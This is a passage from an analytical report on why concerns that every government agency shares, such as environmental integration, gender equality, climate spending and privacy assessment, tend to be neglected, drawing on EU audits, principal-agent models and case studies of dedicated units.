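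A Joint Expert Group, made up of one transport expert and one environment expert from each country, also helped the transport ministers. In principle, its members acted independently of their governments. The group reviewed policy options, wrote about the use of targets and helped build trust between departments that had often been distant. But neither the Council nor the Commission was clearly responsible for its reports, so its advice was likely to have influence mainly when it suited one of them.

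Specialist environment units inside other departments were a third product. *The Future of the Cardiff process* credits the process with new units and committees in the Commission and in national governments, some of them in fields where integration had been very weak. This may give Cardiff too much credit, because Fergusson and colleagues had traced the Joint Expert Group to other initiatives, and some of the Commission's units to its earlier internal reforms. The European Environment Agency's *Environmental policy integration in Europe* (2005) reports that several countries now had environment units in their other ministries, but that it was difficult to tell whether such reorganisation was helping.

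### The risk of dilution

Another objection is that integration can weaken environmental policy even when officials carry it out. The political scientist Angela Liberatore made this argument in 1997, and Persson (2004) sets it out in *Environmental Policy Integration*, a literature review for the Stockholm Environment Institute. Integration assumes that officials will adjust each of two concerns to fit the other, which works only if the two have similar weight. If one is much heavier, officials make nearly all the adjustments to the lighter one, which is diluted as a result.

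Suppose a transport ministry wants to build a road through a wetland. Without integration, an environment agency might oppose the road. With integration, the ministry's planners consider the wetland themselves, move the road slightly and dig a few ponds beside it. They can truthfully say they took the environment into account, and the agency may find it harder to object.

Something like this happened during the Cardiff process. The finance ministers used their strategy to stress that environmental policy should take more account of economic and social concerns, nearly the reverse of what they had been asked to do. In June 2002 the industry and energy ministers focused on fitting environmental policy to the needs of the economy. The European Environment Agency warned that close coordination between departments can lead to "a sort of reverse integration". It cited the EU's proposed law on chemicals,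 where Commission officials responsible for competitiveness pressed their agenda on other departments, including the environment department.

Sweden's experience suggests how dilution can happen without anyone intending it. In 1998 the government made 24 national agencies responsible for the environmental effects of their sectors. Each had to identify these effects, propose goals, make sure people acted on them and monitor progress. Persson reports that an evaluation in 2004 found limited progress, partly because the agencies thought their mandate was unclear. Agencies whose sectors did obvious environmental damage lacked money and authority and faced conflicting goals, while those whose sectors did indirect damage lacked expertise and were unsure what the task meant. The government had not said which goal should take priority in a conflict, so the agencies, and sometimes a single civil servant,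 had to decide.

Persson points out that "similar weight" is hard to measure, and that people may find the requirement too strict or not strict enough. William Lafferty, whose work she also reviews, argues that environmental goals deserve priority, not just equal weight, because damage to the systems that support life can be irreversible. He accepts that democratic decisions must limit this priority. Others see integration as a way to remove contradictions between policies and find solutions that benefit both sides.

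Dilution also has to be judged against what would realistically have happened otherwise. The ponds are a small gain if the ministry would have ignored the environment agency, but a loss if the agency would have stopped the road. The Brundtland commission had found that environment agencies seldom had the power to stop much.

### How good is the evidence?

Jordan and Lenschow (2010), in *Policy paper environmental policy integration*, reviewed the research more than a decade after Cardiff. They found widespread political commitment to integration, especially in industrialised countries, but deep disagreement about how to apply it. Practice appeared to lag well behind commitment, though they called the evidence for this widely held view "rather fragmented" and knowledge about outcomes "very sparse indeed". Governments seemed badly prepared to fill the gap. Jordan and Lenschow also found few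 good practices that one country could easily copy from another.

The lag is therefore a reasonable conclusion from many partial studies, but nobody has measured its size. Most evaluations of the Cardiff process, like those of gender mainstreaming, examined documents and procedures. They found that ministers wrote weak strategies, but they cannot show how clean Europe would have been without those strategies, so the process may have done some good that nobody recorded.

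### Counting climate spending

In 2013 EU leaders agreed that at least 20 per cent of the 2014–2020 budget should go to climate action. Unlike gender equality, climate had a common method for adding up spending across departments. In June 2021 the Commission reported that the EU had met the target by spending €216 billion, or 20.1 per cent of the budget. The European Court of Auditors estimated in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) that the Commission had overstated this spending by at least €72 billion. Subtracting €72 billion leaves about €144 billion, or about 13 per cent of the budget.

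The Commission gives each type of spending a marker of 100 per cent if it expects the spending to contribute significantly to climate goals, 40 per cent if it expects a moderate contribution, and zero if it expects an insignificant one. It adapted the markers from a system that the OECD introduced in 1998 to show which aid projects had environmental aims. The OECD did not intend its markers to produce exact sums.

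The choice of marker can decide whether an agency meets its climate target. In an invented example, an agency shares €1 million equally among 100 farms and has promised to spend 20 per cent of it on the climate. Each €10,000 payment adds €10,000 to the climate total with a 100 per cent marker, €4,000 with a 40 per cent marker and nothing with a zero marker. The agency gives the 100 per cent marker to 20 organic farms, reports €200,000 of climate spending and announces that it has met the target.

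An auditor then decides that organic farming makes only a moderate contribution and lowers the marker to 40 per cent. Reported climate spending falls to €80,000, or 8 per cent of the budget. At that marker, the agency would need 50 organic farms to reach its target. At the higher marker, it can report the same result with 20 farms, and no farmer has to change how they farm.

The Commission had similar freedom for some funds, because EU law fixed the markers for the regional and rural funds but not for direct payments to farmers, research or the Connecting Europe Facility, which pays for transport and energy links. The Commission reassessed the Facility's projects using the markers for the following budget, which raised the fund's climate total from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without this increase, the overall figure would have been about €206 billion, or 19 per cent, just short of the target.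 The auditors do not allege that the Commission made the change to reach the target, but they note that rail projects received a 100 per cent marker under the Facility and a 40 per cent marker under the regional funds.

They found other weaknesses that a better choice of markers would not cure:

- The Commission mostly counted money that it had planned or committed, so projects that were delayed or never went ahead could still add to the total.
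- For the European Social Fund it counted money spent by national governments as well, which added €1.5 billion.
- It had no marker for harm. Spending that raised emissions counted as zero and took nothing off the total. France, by contrast, marked 1.7 per cent of its national budget as unfavourable to the environment.
- It assigned the markers on the basis of expected effects and had no system for checking what the spending did for the climate.

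The Commission defended its method as cheap and easy to apply, which matters when hundreds of thousands of payments must be added into one total. The auditors' figure of 13 per cent has limits too. They used the same three markers, relied on existing studies and samples, and called their sums indicative. Their figure is a more cautious estimate of spending that probably has some climate purpose, and it does not measure how far emissions fell. However, the auditors also cite a study that found the markers for the regional funds generally reasonable.

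### What the auditors found about farming

Farm spending made up about half of the reported climate total and over 80 per cent of the overstatement. The auditors' main corrections were as follows.

| Type of farm spending | Counted by the Commission (€ billion) | Likely excess (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| "Greening" part of direct payments | 28.0 | none |
| Rest of direct payments | 17.5 | 17.5 |
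| Areas with natural constraints, such as poor land | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Environment and climate schemes | 15.7 | 9.4 |
| Organic farming | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Village renewal and local development | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The likely excess is €59.1 billion. For organic farming and the environment and climate schemes, the auditors in effect lowered the marker from 100 to 40 per cent, as in the invented example. For the other three groups with an excess, they lowered it to zero.

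The case for counting the rest of direct payments was especially weak. Farmers who break certain environmental and safety rules can lose part of their payment. The Commission used 20 per cent of the payment as a stand-in for this penalty and applied a 40 per cent marker to it, so 8 per cent of the payment counted. The auditors objected that actual penalties were far below 20 per cent, that many farmers received only a warning and that small farms were exempt, and they judged the contribution negligible.

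Village renewal did no better. Of 17 projects the auditors sampled, ten were local roads, which they considered harmful to the climate, and two were linked to climate action.

Greening shows why the auditors described their estimate as a minimum. It paid farmers for practices meant to help the environment, but studies found that it changed farming on only about 2 to 5 per cent of farmland, since most farmers already met the requirements. An evaluation published by the Commission called its effect on emissions "highly uncertain, but probably low". The auditors still kept the €28 billion of greening money in their total, because the law named climate among greening's aims and they accepted that this met the Commission's rules.

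Emissions from EU farms had not fallen since 2010. This doesn't prove the money was wasted, because emissions might otherwise have risen, and some of the spending was meant to help farms adapt to climate change. But modelling studies suggested that without direct payments the EU's farm emissions would be 2.5 to 4.2 per cent lower, mainly because farmers would keep fewer cattle, though higher production abroad would cancel out part of the reduction. Some of the money counted as climate spending may therefore have helped to keep emissions up.

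### The 2021–2027 budget

For 2021–2027 the EU raised its climate spending target to 30 per cent and set targets for individual programmes, such as 35 per cent for research. The Commission kept its basic method but improved some markers. In 2022 the auditors expected most of the old problems to remain. A higher target also gives officials more reason to choose generous markers.

The EU made progress with its pandemic recovery fund, which had a climate target of 37 per cent and a rule against significant harm to the environment. However, the Commission calculated the fund's climate share in advance from the cost estimates in governments' plans. The auditors also found that some milestones that triggered payments had no clear link to climate goals.

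The auditors asked the Commission to identify harmful spending and issue common guidelines by June 2025. They also asked it to report by December 2025 what climate spending had contributed to the EU's climate goals, and to base its farming figures on scientific evidence by June 2026. The Commission had turned down some earlier requests of this kind. In 2016 the auditors recommended a system for monitoring how climate action was carried out, and the Commission refused because it would create extra work for national governments. In 2021 they asked for a yearly assessment of how farm measures affected emissions. The Commission replied that a meaningful assessment needed several years of data, since other things also drive emissions, and that it would leave the question to periodic evaluations. That is a fair point about emissions, but the Commission was publishing a climate spending figure every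 year.

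## Why does a concern fade when every agency shares it?

Agencies with little in common neglected gender equality and the environment in much the same ways, so the neglect probably stems from how agencies work rather than from either subject. Economists, political scientists and sociologists have suggested several causes, which can operate together in the same ministry but call for different remedies.

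### Two tasks and one supply of effort

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure some of them better than others. One of their examples is paying teachers by test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but hardly measure curiosity, so critics of such pay expected teachers to neglect curiosity.

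In the model, the employer cannot see effort, only results mixed with random error. Pay is a fixed sum plus a reward for each unit of measured result. The worker weighs expected pay against the burden of the effort. In the main version of the model, this burden depends only on total effort, so spending more time on one task makes time on every other task more burdensome.

Suppose an official puts effort e1 into the department's main task and e2 into a shared concern. The cost of effort is (e1 + e2)²/2, and the rewards are 0.6 and 0.1 per unit. The official chooses e1 and e2 to make this sum as large as possible:

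0.6e1 + 0.1e2 − (e1 + e2)²/2

Another unit of effort costs the official e1 + e2 on either task, but it earns 0.6 on the main task and only 0.1 on the concern. The official therefore puts all effort into the main task and stops when the cost of another unit reaches 0.6. At that point e1 = 0.6 and e2 = 0, and the net gain is 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18. Moving 0.1 of effort to the concern would leave the cost unchanged but cut the reward from 0.36 to 0.31.

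So a concern can carry a reward and still get no effort. Raising that reward from 0.1 to 0.5 would change nothing, but at 0.7 the official would abandon the main task and work only on the concern.

Rewards can be unequal even if the employer values both tasks equally. A worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for pay that depends partly on luck, so employers reward a badly measured task less. When tasks do not compete for effort, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best reward is B/(1 + rcσ²), where B is the value of an extra unit to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If B, r and c all equal 1, the best reward is 0.6 when the error variance is 2/3 and 0.1 when it is 9. An employer who set each reward as though the other task did not exist would choose the rewards in the example, and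 nobody would work on the concern.

The result changes if staff care about the concern for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for workers who enjoy some of their work, and they analyse unpaid activities that a worker values personally. The same reasoning covers an official who believes in equality. Suppose work on the concern is worth 0.7e2 − e2²/2 to the official personally, so the first bit of effort is worth 0.7 per unit and later effort is worth less. With the reward of 0.1 added, an extra unit brings 0.8 − e2. The official works on the concern until this falls to 0.6, the reward on the main task, which gives e2 = 0.2 and leaves e1 = 0.4.

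Small changes in reward now matter. Raising the reward for the concern from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts e2 to 0.3. Cutting the reward for the main task from 0.6 to 0.5 has the same effect on e2, although total effort falls. If the main task's reward rises to 0.8, even this conscientious official puts no effort into the concern. An official who cared less, valuing the first bit of effort at under 0.5, would have put no effort into it even at the original rewards.

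Employers can therefore get more work on a task either by rewarding it or by rewarding competing tasks less. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when nobody can measure an essential task, the best pay may be a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure the worker's other task.

The model must be adapted to government, where few officials earn bonuses. Legislators and presidents can still reward or punish an agency through its budget, its powers and unpleasant hearings, as the legal scholar Eric Biber points out in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). The all-or-nothing result also depends on effort being fully interchangeable between tasks, but some tasks help each other. A good test of whether competition for effort holds officials back would be to relax their main target, change nothing about the concern, and see whether they do more for it. The Kenyan road engineers whose contracts rewarded only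 good roads would have been suitable subjects.

### Secondary missions

Biber applies this reasoning to whole agencies. He argues that they neglect "secondary goals" that interfere with the main goal and are hard to measure. This can happen even when an agency sincerely shares the secondary goal, because Congress cannot be sure of its sincerity and has to monitor performance, which favours goals that are easier to measure.

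The political scientist James Q. Wilson put more weight on culture in *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989). He argued that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks. In one of his cases, which Biber retells, the FBI long preferred pursuing bank robberies and kidnappings to pursuing drug distribution and other organised crime. Robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and carried less risk of corrupting the agents.

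An agency could in principle avoid this problem by learning to measure its secondary goals, but Biber thinks its staffing and history often prevent it from doing so. Government usually pays less than private firms and has little room for bonuses, so agencies rely on their mission to attract and motivate staff. This makes staff loyal but slow to take on a goal that legislators add later.

Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. Its founding law of 1897 concerned timber and water. Congress added wildlife, recreation and grazing in 1960, and in 1976 required the Service to maintain the diversity of plants and animals. But the Service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s. Biber acknowledges that the White House and congressional committees were pressing for more timber, so the mission was one of several causes.

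An earlier episode is better evidence of the mission's influence. In the 1920s and 1930s the Service kept prioritizing timber on Washington State's Olympic Peninsula, and as a result lost control of the land to the new National Park Service. An agency that was only following rewards would probably have compromised. When an agency neglects a concern even though it loses something it wants by doing so, that is a sign that its culture is influencing its decisions.

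By about 1990, however, surveys found that Forest Service employees had come to want the agency to put wildlife and recreation first but believed it still put timber first. They were in much the same position as the conscientious official whose main task carries a reward of 0.8.

### Decoupling

An organisation can also adopt a policy without changing what it does. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this in 1977 and called it decoupling. They argued that organisations take on offices, plans and procedures partly because outsiders expect a well-run organisation to have them. These bring legitimacy and funds, whether or not they help with the work. When the formal procedures would get in the way, managers keep them separate from the daily work. Managers also avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and people assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith.

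A concern can fade without anyone lying about it. After the Beijing conference, a donor agency would have looked backward without a gender policy, so its head office wrote one, and the staff running irrigation projects carried on as before.

Environmental policy integration had features that made decoupling likely. Persson calls it one of the principles of sustainable development that were "relatively easy to agree upon", and quotes other researchers who concluded that it had served as a "rhetorical reference point" without becoming a strategy. Agenda 21, the action plan from the UN's 1992 conference in Rio de Janeiro, mostly proposed what Persson calls "value-neutral" procedures, such as reviews and monitoring. Governments that disagree about roads and farming can all accept a procedure, because it doesn't commit them to a particular result.

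Wilson's account of public management suggests why officials might settle for the form. He observes that government agencies must serve goals that outsiders choose, and that their managers attend more to constraints than to tasks. A manager who treats equality as one more constraint wants to show that the department has met it, and a document is usually enough. In the two-task model, the document would be a third task that is easy to measure and would take little effort to complete.

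If decoupling has occurred, the paperwork should improve while the decisions stay the same. A researcher could compare the roads a ministry approved before and after it made gender analysis compulsory. If the analyses grew longer every year but the ministry kept building the same kinds of road, that would support the Dutch officials who called their screening "an administrative ritual." The comparison would need to cover several years, because a policy that starts on paper may change practice later, once somebody has the job of asking about it.

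### Too many priorities

Shared duties usually arrive one at a time, and each looks small. The National Environmental Policy Act required all American federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of what they do. Biber lists other duties that Congress has placed on all agencies, including reducing paperwork, releasing information on request, limiting the burden on small businesses and ending racial discrimination in the programmes they fund. Each duty is reasonable, but the same staff have to meet all of them.

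Suppose an official has four hours a week left after the main job, and each shared concern needs two hours for any useful work. With two concerns, both get proper attention. With eight, the official can handle two properly and ignore six, or give each half an hour, which is only enough to fill in a form. This would happen even if every concern carried an equal reward, so overload is a separate cause from unequal rewards. If overload is the cause, attention to one concern should drop soon after the government adds another, as happened at Norway's aid agency when corruption, HIV and the environment displaced gender equality.

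Ranking the duties is of limited help. Biber notes that Congress apparently told the National Park Service to put conservation ahead of facilities for visitors. The Service still has to decide how many car parks to allow.

### Responsibility that belongs to no one

When 20 departments share a duty, each one bears the full cost of its own work but gets a fraction of the credit. Suppose some work would cost a department 1 and be worth 10 to the city. If all 20 share the credit equally, the department that does the work spends 1 and gets back 0.5. It will leave the work to the others, who have the same reason not to do it.

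Holmstrom and Milgrom also argue against shared responsibility, for a different reason. In their model of two workers with many small tasks, it is never best to make both responsible for the same task. When a reward is based on an imperfect measure, a worker's pay depends partly on luck, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk. If two people are responsible, the employer pays this cost twice. The result supports naming one owner for each task, but it doesn't prove that shared duties lapse.

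A duty can also get lost between the levels of a single agency. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), Wilson attributed many failures to the different roles and incentives of administrators at different levels. Their roles don't fit together, so problems go unaddressed. For instance, a minister might announce a commitment, and a division head might assume that the front-line staff know what it involves, though nobody has told them.

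A simple check is to ask people in each department who would be held responsible for a serious failure on the concern. If they name one another or nobody, no one is responsible for it. The European Commission's group for steering gender mainstreaming might have done poorly on this check, since few of its members were formally responsible for the subject in their own departments.

### Missing expertise

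An official can have the time and a clear duty to do the work and still not know how. Biber's account of the Forest Service suggests that sensible recruitment can unintentionally create this gap. The Service hired people whose training matched its mission, and in the 1950s more than 90 per cent of its professional staff were foresters. It promoted long-serving employees to senior posts, so few people with another background reached the top.

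It is hard for people to notice their own lack of expertise. Through the 1960s and 1970s, foresters tended to think of wildlife as deer, which benefit from many forestry practices. A forester could therefore believe that logging was good for wildlife and see no need for advice. But logging old forest harms the spotted owl, which depends on it.

If a shared concern fades for lack of expertise, the work should improve when a specialist joins the team, even if targets and rewards stay the same. Evaluators at the European Investment Bank reported something like this for gender specialists, though the bank may have assigned those specialists to its more promising projects.

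### The loop between missing measurement and missing attention

If nobody measures progress on a concern, managers cannot tell who is handling it well and cannot reward them, so staff put their effort elsewhere. Measuring progress also goes unrewarded, so the next year's figures are missing too. Ministers see nothing alarming in the figures they do receive and have no reason to ask for others.

An agency can also fail to collect data and then cite the lack of data as a reason not to act, as happened with the spotted owl. Wildlife biologists began warning in the 1970s that logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest threatened the owl and other species, but the Forest Service was slow to collect information about them. Biber cites a history by Steven Yaffee in which a participant recalls officials refusing to change timber plans because they lacked "adequate data". In 1991 Congress's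 audit office found that the Forest Service and another land agency regularly failed to do the wildlife monitoring promised in their own plans.

Yaffee suspected that officials preferred not to know, since the facts could only hinder logging. Biber is more cautious and leaves open whether earlier figures would have changed the decisions, given the political and economic pressure on the Service.

Other scholars have argued that an agency has good reason to break the loop itself, because better measures would let it take credit for work that nobody can see. Biber accepts that the incentive exists but lists several obstacles:

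- People disagree about what counts as scenic beauty or a wilderness experience, so no measure will satisfy everyone.
- Some measures cost too much. A researcher in the mid-1980s estimated that full information on yearly changes in one bird species, in one national forest, could cost over $1 million a year.
- The figures may not reflect the agency's own work. The Forest Service could clean up its part of a river and still report dirty water because of a neighbouring landowner.

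The last obstacle gives an agency a reason to measure its own conduct, which it controls, instead of the state of the world.

The clearest evidence of this loop would be officials paying more attention to a concern after an independent body began publishing figures on it, with no new law, money or staff. That would show the concern had faded partly because it was hard to see. But attention does not guarantee action. Europe's transport ministers quoted their indicators while transport emissions kept growing.

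### Which causes affect acting, which affect tracking, and what would cure them

A competing mission mainly affects acting on a concern, and has less effect on tracking it. Foresters cannot both clear-cut a valley and keep it wild, but they can count its owls without giving up any timber. The mission affects tracking too if officials expect the count to bring restrictions. The measurement loop affects tracking first and acting later, because without measurements managers have nothing on which to base rewards. The other causes affect both jobs if the same staff do both, since tracking also takes time, skill and someone to answer for it.

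| Cause | What it mainly affects | What should cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal rewards | Both | Reward the concern more or the main task less, or give them to different people |
| Competing mission | Acting | Split the agency, or let another agency comment on or block its decisions |
| Decoupling | Both | Check decisions and results instead of documents |
| Too many priorities | Both | Cut the number of shared duties |
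| No owner | Both | Make one person or body responsible |
| Missing expertise | Both | Hire specialists and involve them early |
| Measurement loop | Tracking | Pay for measurement separately, or have an outsider do it |

Some of these cures conflict. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is better to give one person the tasks that are hard to measure and another the tasks that are easy to measure, with stronger rewards for the second person, even if the two are equally able. An agency with competing missions seems to need its work divided in the same way. American policymakers followed this logic after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the housing crash, when they reorganised the agencies involved to give each a sharper focus.

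A Cato Institute review of Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail* describes the cases that made this idea attractive, including the American offshore oil regulator and a Japanese nuclear regulator that also had to promote nuclear power. But failures alone don't show that conflicting duties were to blame, since Biber points out that every federal agency has several goals.

Separating missions into different agencies can also do harm. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that unclear priorities damage performance, but that one agency with competing missions can still outperform two separate ones if the underlying tasks need coordination. In the model, coordination matters most where confusion over priorities is worst. The tasks in Stockholm's snow clearing are hard to separate, because an equality office could change the order of clearing only together with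 the people who run the ploughs. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept that some tasks cannot be separated, such as working quickly and making a good product.

A second conflict concerns rewards. If officials neglect a concern because it earns them too little, a government should set a firm target and reward those who meet it. In a decoupled organisation, the same target mostly produces better documents, which may be part of what happened with the World Bank's gender tag. Checking results instead of documents would avoid the problem, but only for concerns that can already be measured well.

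Naming a focal point in every department and asking each for a yearly report gives the concern an owner, but it also gives every department another duty, which can make overload worse. If this is done for eight concerns, the same few people may end up as the focal points for all of them. Handing the concern to a single outside body would relieve the departments but bring back the problem of coordination.

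That problem is smaller for tracking a concern than for acting on it, but an outsider counting injuries on the ice still needs records from hospitals and the transport department. Keeping those records is another unrewarded task for their staff, and any gaps or errors in the records will carry over into the count.

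## Have dedicated units done better?

A dedicated unit removes several causes of neglect because its staff know the subject and have no competing main task. Some units have done visibly better work than departments that gave the same duty to busy officials. But governments have found it easy to underfund, sideline or close such units, and the units' successes have depended heavily on who led and backed them.

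### Two departments and one technology

In 2002 Congress told US federal agencies to assess privacy effects before they bought or developed computer systems that would hold personal information. The White House budget office then listed what an assessment should contain, including the threats to privacy, the alternatives, ways of reducing the risks and the reasons for the final design. This was mainstreaming by statute, since every agency had the duty whatever its mission. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) examined how two departments carried out this duty when each planned to put radio tags (small chips that a device can read without touching them) in travel documents.

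The State Department wanted every new passport to contain a radio tag storing the owner's photograph and printed details. Someone with the right equipment might secretly copy the data, which is called skimming, or pick out Americans in a crowd. Officials had discussed skimming since January 2003, but the department's published privacy assessment was no more than two pages long and did not mention radio tags or their risks. In February 2005 the department argued that the data needed no encryption because anyone who opened the passport could read the same information. It asked for tests of the passport's weaknesses that month, several months after finishing the assessment.

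After critics objected, the department added shielding to the cover, a locking code and encryption, which delayed the passports by a year. It never examined whether a radio tag was the right technology.

The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put tags in the forms that foreign visitors carry, to record when they left the country by land. Each tag would hold only a number linked to a database. The department published two assessments, of eight and 33 pages, that described the system and charted the threats and countermeasures. Its chief privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, and the department used their comments in later assessments and in the design. It did this even though the budget office let agencies skip assessments for systems that covered only foreigners. One campaign group called the work a model for other national security systems, but a senator who had written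 the law complained that it came too late.

Homeland Security abandoned the tags in February 2007 because they could not show that the person leaving was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the scrutiny begun by the privacy assessments made this decision much easier. But the stated reason was technical, and Congress's auditors had reported the same fault a month earlier. The comparison therefore shows that one department examined privacy far more thoroughly than the other. It offers less evidence about how much privacy travellers ended up with, because the passports also became safer after outsiders complained.

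### Was the privacy office responsible?

The two departments differed in more than their privacy offices.

| | State Department | Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge of privacy | Assistant secretary for administration, alongside other duties | Chief privacy officer, a post created by statute |
| Other privacy staff | Civil servants, some very experienced, with little authority | Lawyers, technologists and others, including an officer inside the border programme |
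| Outside review | No equivalent body | Advisory committee of privacy and security experts |
| Age of the department | Long established | New, with working habits still forming |
| People affected | American citizens | Foreign visitors |
| Data on the tag | Photograph and personal details | An identifying number |

Bamberger and Mulligan credit the first three differences. The advisory committee probably contributed least to the assessments, because Homeland Security announced its first members in February 2005, after it had written both. The other rows suggest rival explanations. A new department has no settled culture to resist a new concern, and officials may find it easier to write frankly about a tag that holds only a number. But the system covered foreign visitors, and a department might be expected to take less trouble over them because they cannot vote.

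The person in the post also mattered. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the first chief privacy officer, had done similar work at the Commerce Department and at an internet advertising company. She reported directly to the secretary, Tom Ridge, who supported her. She interpreted the statute's rather ambiguous mention of a yearly report to Congress as a right to address Congress without clearance. She kept the secretary and the White House from editing her office's privacy assessments. When colleagues resisted, she could point out that Congress and the press might hear about it.

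Her departure allows a second comparison. The statute stayed the same, but the office weakened after the people changed. Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, set up a central policy office that drew authority away from the privacy office. The privacy post stood empty for ten months, then went to a lawyer with a narrower background in privacy and few ties to privacy professionals outside government.

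Homeland Security's record was not good across the whole department either. According to agency-reported figures for 2006, it lacked a complete and current assessment for 76 per cent of the systems that needed one, compared with 63 per cent at the Defense Department and 50 per cent at the Environmental Protection Agency. The ten-month vacancy may have contributed. The State Department cannot be compared on this measure, because it used different definitions and reported that it had assessed 151 per cent of its systems.

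The difference in quality seems to have extended beyond radio tags. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the campaign group that had praised the border assessment, told the Senate that most State Department assessments were still one or two pages long, while those at Homeland Security were 25 to 35 pages (CDT 2008). Length is a crude measure, but a one-page assessment has little room to discuss threats, alternatives and reasons. So the privacy office appears to have produced thorough assessments without getting the department to assess most of its systems.

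The office also gave legislators someone to question. By October 2007 Congress had held only two hearings that discussed privacy assessments at length, and Homeland Security's privacy officers answered questions at both. Bamberger and Mulligan call their analysis preliminary, and Mulligan had already co-written a critical study of the passport tags. But their comparison is unusually useful because both departments had the same legal duty and hardly anyone outside them was enforcing it.

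### Women's offices and the movement outside

O'Connor Kelly was helped by allies outside government, and research on women's policy agencies suggests that such allies matter a great deal. A women's policy agency is a dedicated unit for women's rights, such as a ministry or a commission. In a 2002 book, the political scientist Laurel Weldon compared how 36 stable democracies had responded to violence against women. She scored governments by how many kinds of action they took, such as changing the law, paying for shelters or training the police. Governments did the most in countries that had both a strong, independent women's movement and an agency with resources and access to policymakers. The number of women in parliament predicted government action less well.

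Weldon's result is a correlation across countries. A strong movement may win both an agency and better laws, in which case the movement could be responsible for laws credited to the agency.

For a 2010 book, Dorothy McBride and Amy Mazur worked with a network of researchers to trace 130 policy debates in 13 Western democracies from the 1970s to the early 2000s, on subjects including abortion, job training, prostitution and women's representation in politics. For each debate they recorded what the women's movement wanted, whether the women's agency argued for it inside government, and how far the decision matched it. They combined statistics and case studies with a method that looks for different sets of conditions leading to the same result. Agencies often took the movement's side, and this could help when other conditions were unfavourable. But movements also won without an agency's help,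 and no single agency design reliably brought success.

A unit that relies on outside allies is vulnerable if they weaken, and the same budget cuts can hit both. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, surveyed 855 women's organisations in 52 countries after the United States and other donors cut foreign aid. One in five expected to close, at least temporarily, within a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At least 1 million women have lost access to aid* (2026). Both UN Women and these groups have an interest in stressing their need for money, but if many of the groups close, UN Women will have fewer allies to defend it.

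### Influence without authority

Most dedicated units cannot order anyone to do anything. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who had headed the civil rights office at Homeland Security, set out a general theory of such units in *Offices of Goodness* (2014). She describes three choices for legislators who want an agency to respect a value that may get in the way of its mission, as civil rights may for a police force trying to prevent crime. They can try to spread the value among all the agency's staff, which is mainstreaming. They can give a bigger part in the decisions to another agency that already cares about the value. Or they can create a small office for it inside the agency, which she calls an "Office of Goodness".

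Staff in such an office can advise but do not run operations. In a 2013 version of the article, Schlanger warned against taking their effectiveness for granted. Someone has to deliberately build and maintain both the office's influence and its commitment.

An office can lose its access or its independence, and protecting one can endanger the other. Suppose a civil rights adviser objects to every plan for a new border checkpoint, and the planners stop inviting her to meetings. She then learns of their plans only when they are final. If she objects less often to keep her access, she may end up approving plans she was hired to question.

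Bamberger and Mulligan found the same tension in their recommendations. They wanted privacy officers to be independent, to work inside operating teams and to report to the agency head. But an officer who belongs to a team is less independent of it, and one whose status comes from the agency head depends on that person's goodwill. They also cite research suggesting that people who see themselves as monitors tend to cooperate less. O'Connor Kelly combined these roles for a while, with a sympathetic secretary and a right to address Congress that she had largely claimed for herself.

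Gender units in aid agencies more often lost influence. Risby and Todd found that many agencies had cut the number of gender specialists or kept it low. These agencies passed the work to consultants and to junior or part-time staff, who could not sway policy talks with governments or the colleagues designing projects. The remaining specialists had too many responsibilities to train everyone else properly. The World Food Programme disbanded its gender unit.

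Mainstreaming may have contributed to this decline. Its supporters wanted to move gender out of what one writer quoted by Risby and Todd called a "peripheral backwater of specialist women's institutions". But if gender is supposed to be everyone's responsibility, a manager who needs to save money can more easily argue that the agency no longer needs specialists.

### Units that governments closed

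Staying out of politics does not protect a unit either. For 23 years the Office of Technology Assessment gave the US Congress non-partisan analysis of technical questions. It made no decisions and ran no programmes. Congress withdrew the office's funding in 1995, even though it had 143 full-time staff. Bamberger and Mulligan think the closure made it harder for Congress to monitor how agencies use technology. The case matters for tracking because the office lost its funding even though its job was to inform others.

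In Britain, the Sustainable Development Commission advised the government on sustainability and reported on its performance. The 2010 coalition government withdrew its funding, and the commission closed in March 2011. Ministers cited the need to save money. The environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, also said she wanted to lead the work across government herself rather than delegate it to an outside body. Mainstreaming thus became part of the case for closing a dedicated unit, even though the commission had been checking whether departments kept their promises.

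In March 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed nearly all the staff of its civil rights office, which Schlanger had once run, and of two ombudsman offices that handled immigration complaints. A spokeswoman said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement and added bureaucratic hurdles. Congress had created the offices by statute, and after campaign groups sued, the department said it would still perform the duties the law required. That same month, the Education Department closed seven of the 12 regional branches of its civil rights office as part of cuts it justified on grounds of efficiency.

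Homeland Security justified its cuts by complaining of delays, so its leaders at least believed that what they cut had some influence. If so, a unit that restrains an agency as intended can give the agency's leaders a reason to close it. This probably applies more to units that can delay decisions than to those that only publish figures, but the fate of the Office of Technology Assessment suggests that units that only publish can be closed too.

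### UN Women

In 2010 the UN General Assembly tried to strengthen four weak bodies concerned with women by merging them into UN Women. The four were a special adviser's office, a division of the Secretariat, a development fund and a research institute. The new agency opened in January 2011. Its job was to help governments agree on standards and apply them, to run projects, and to lead and coordinate the rest of the UN system's work on gender equality.

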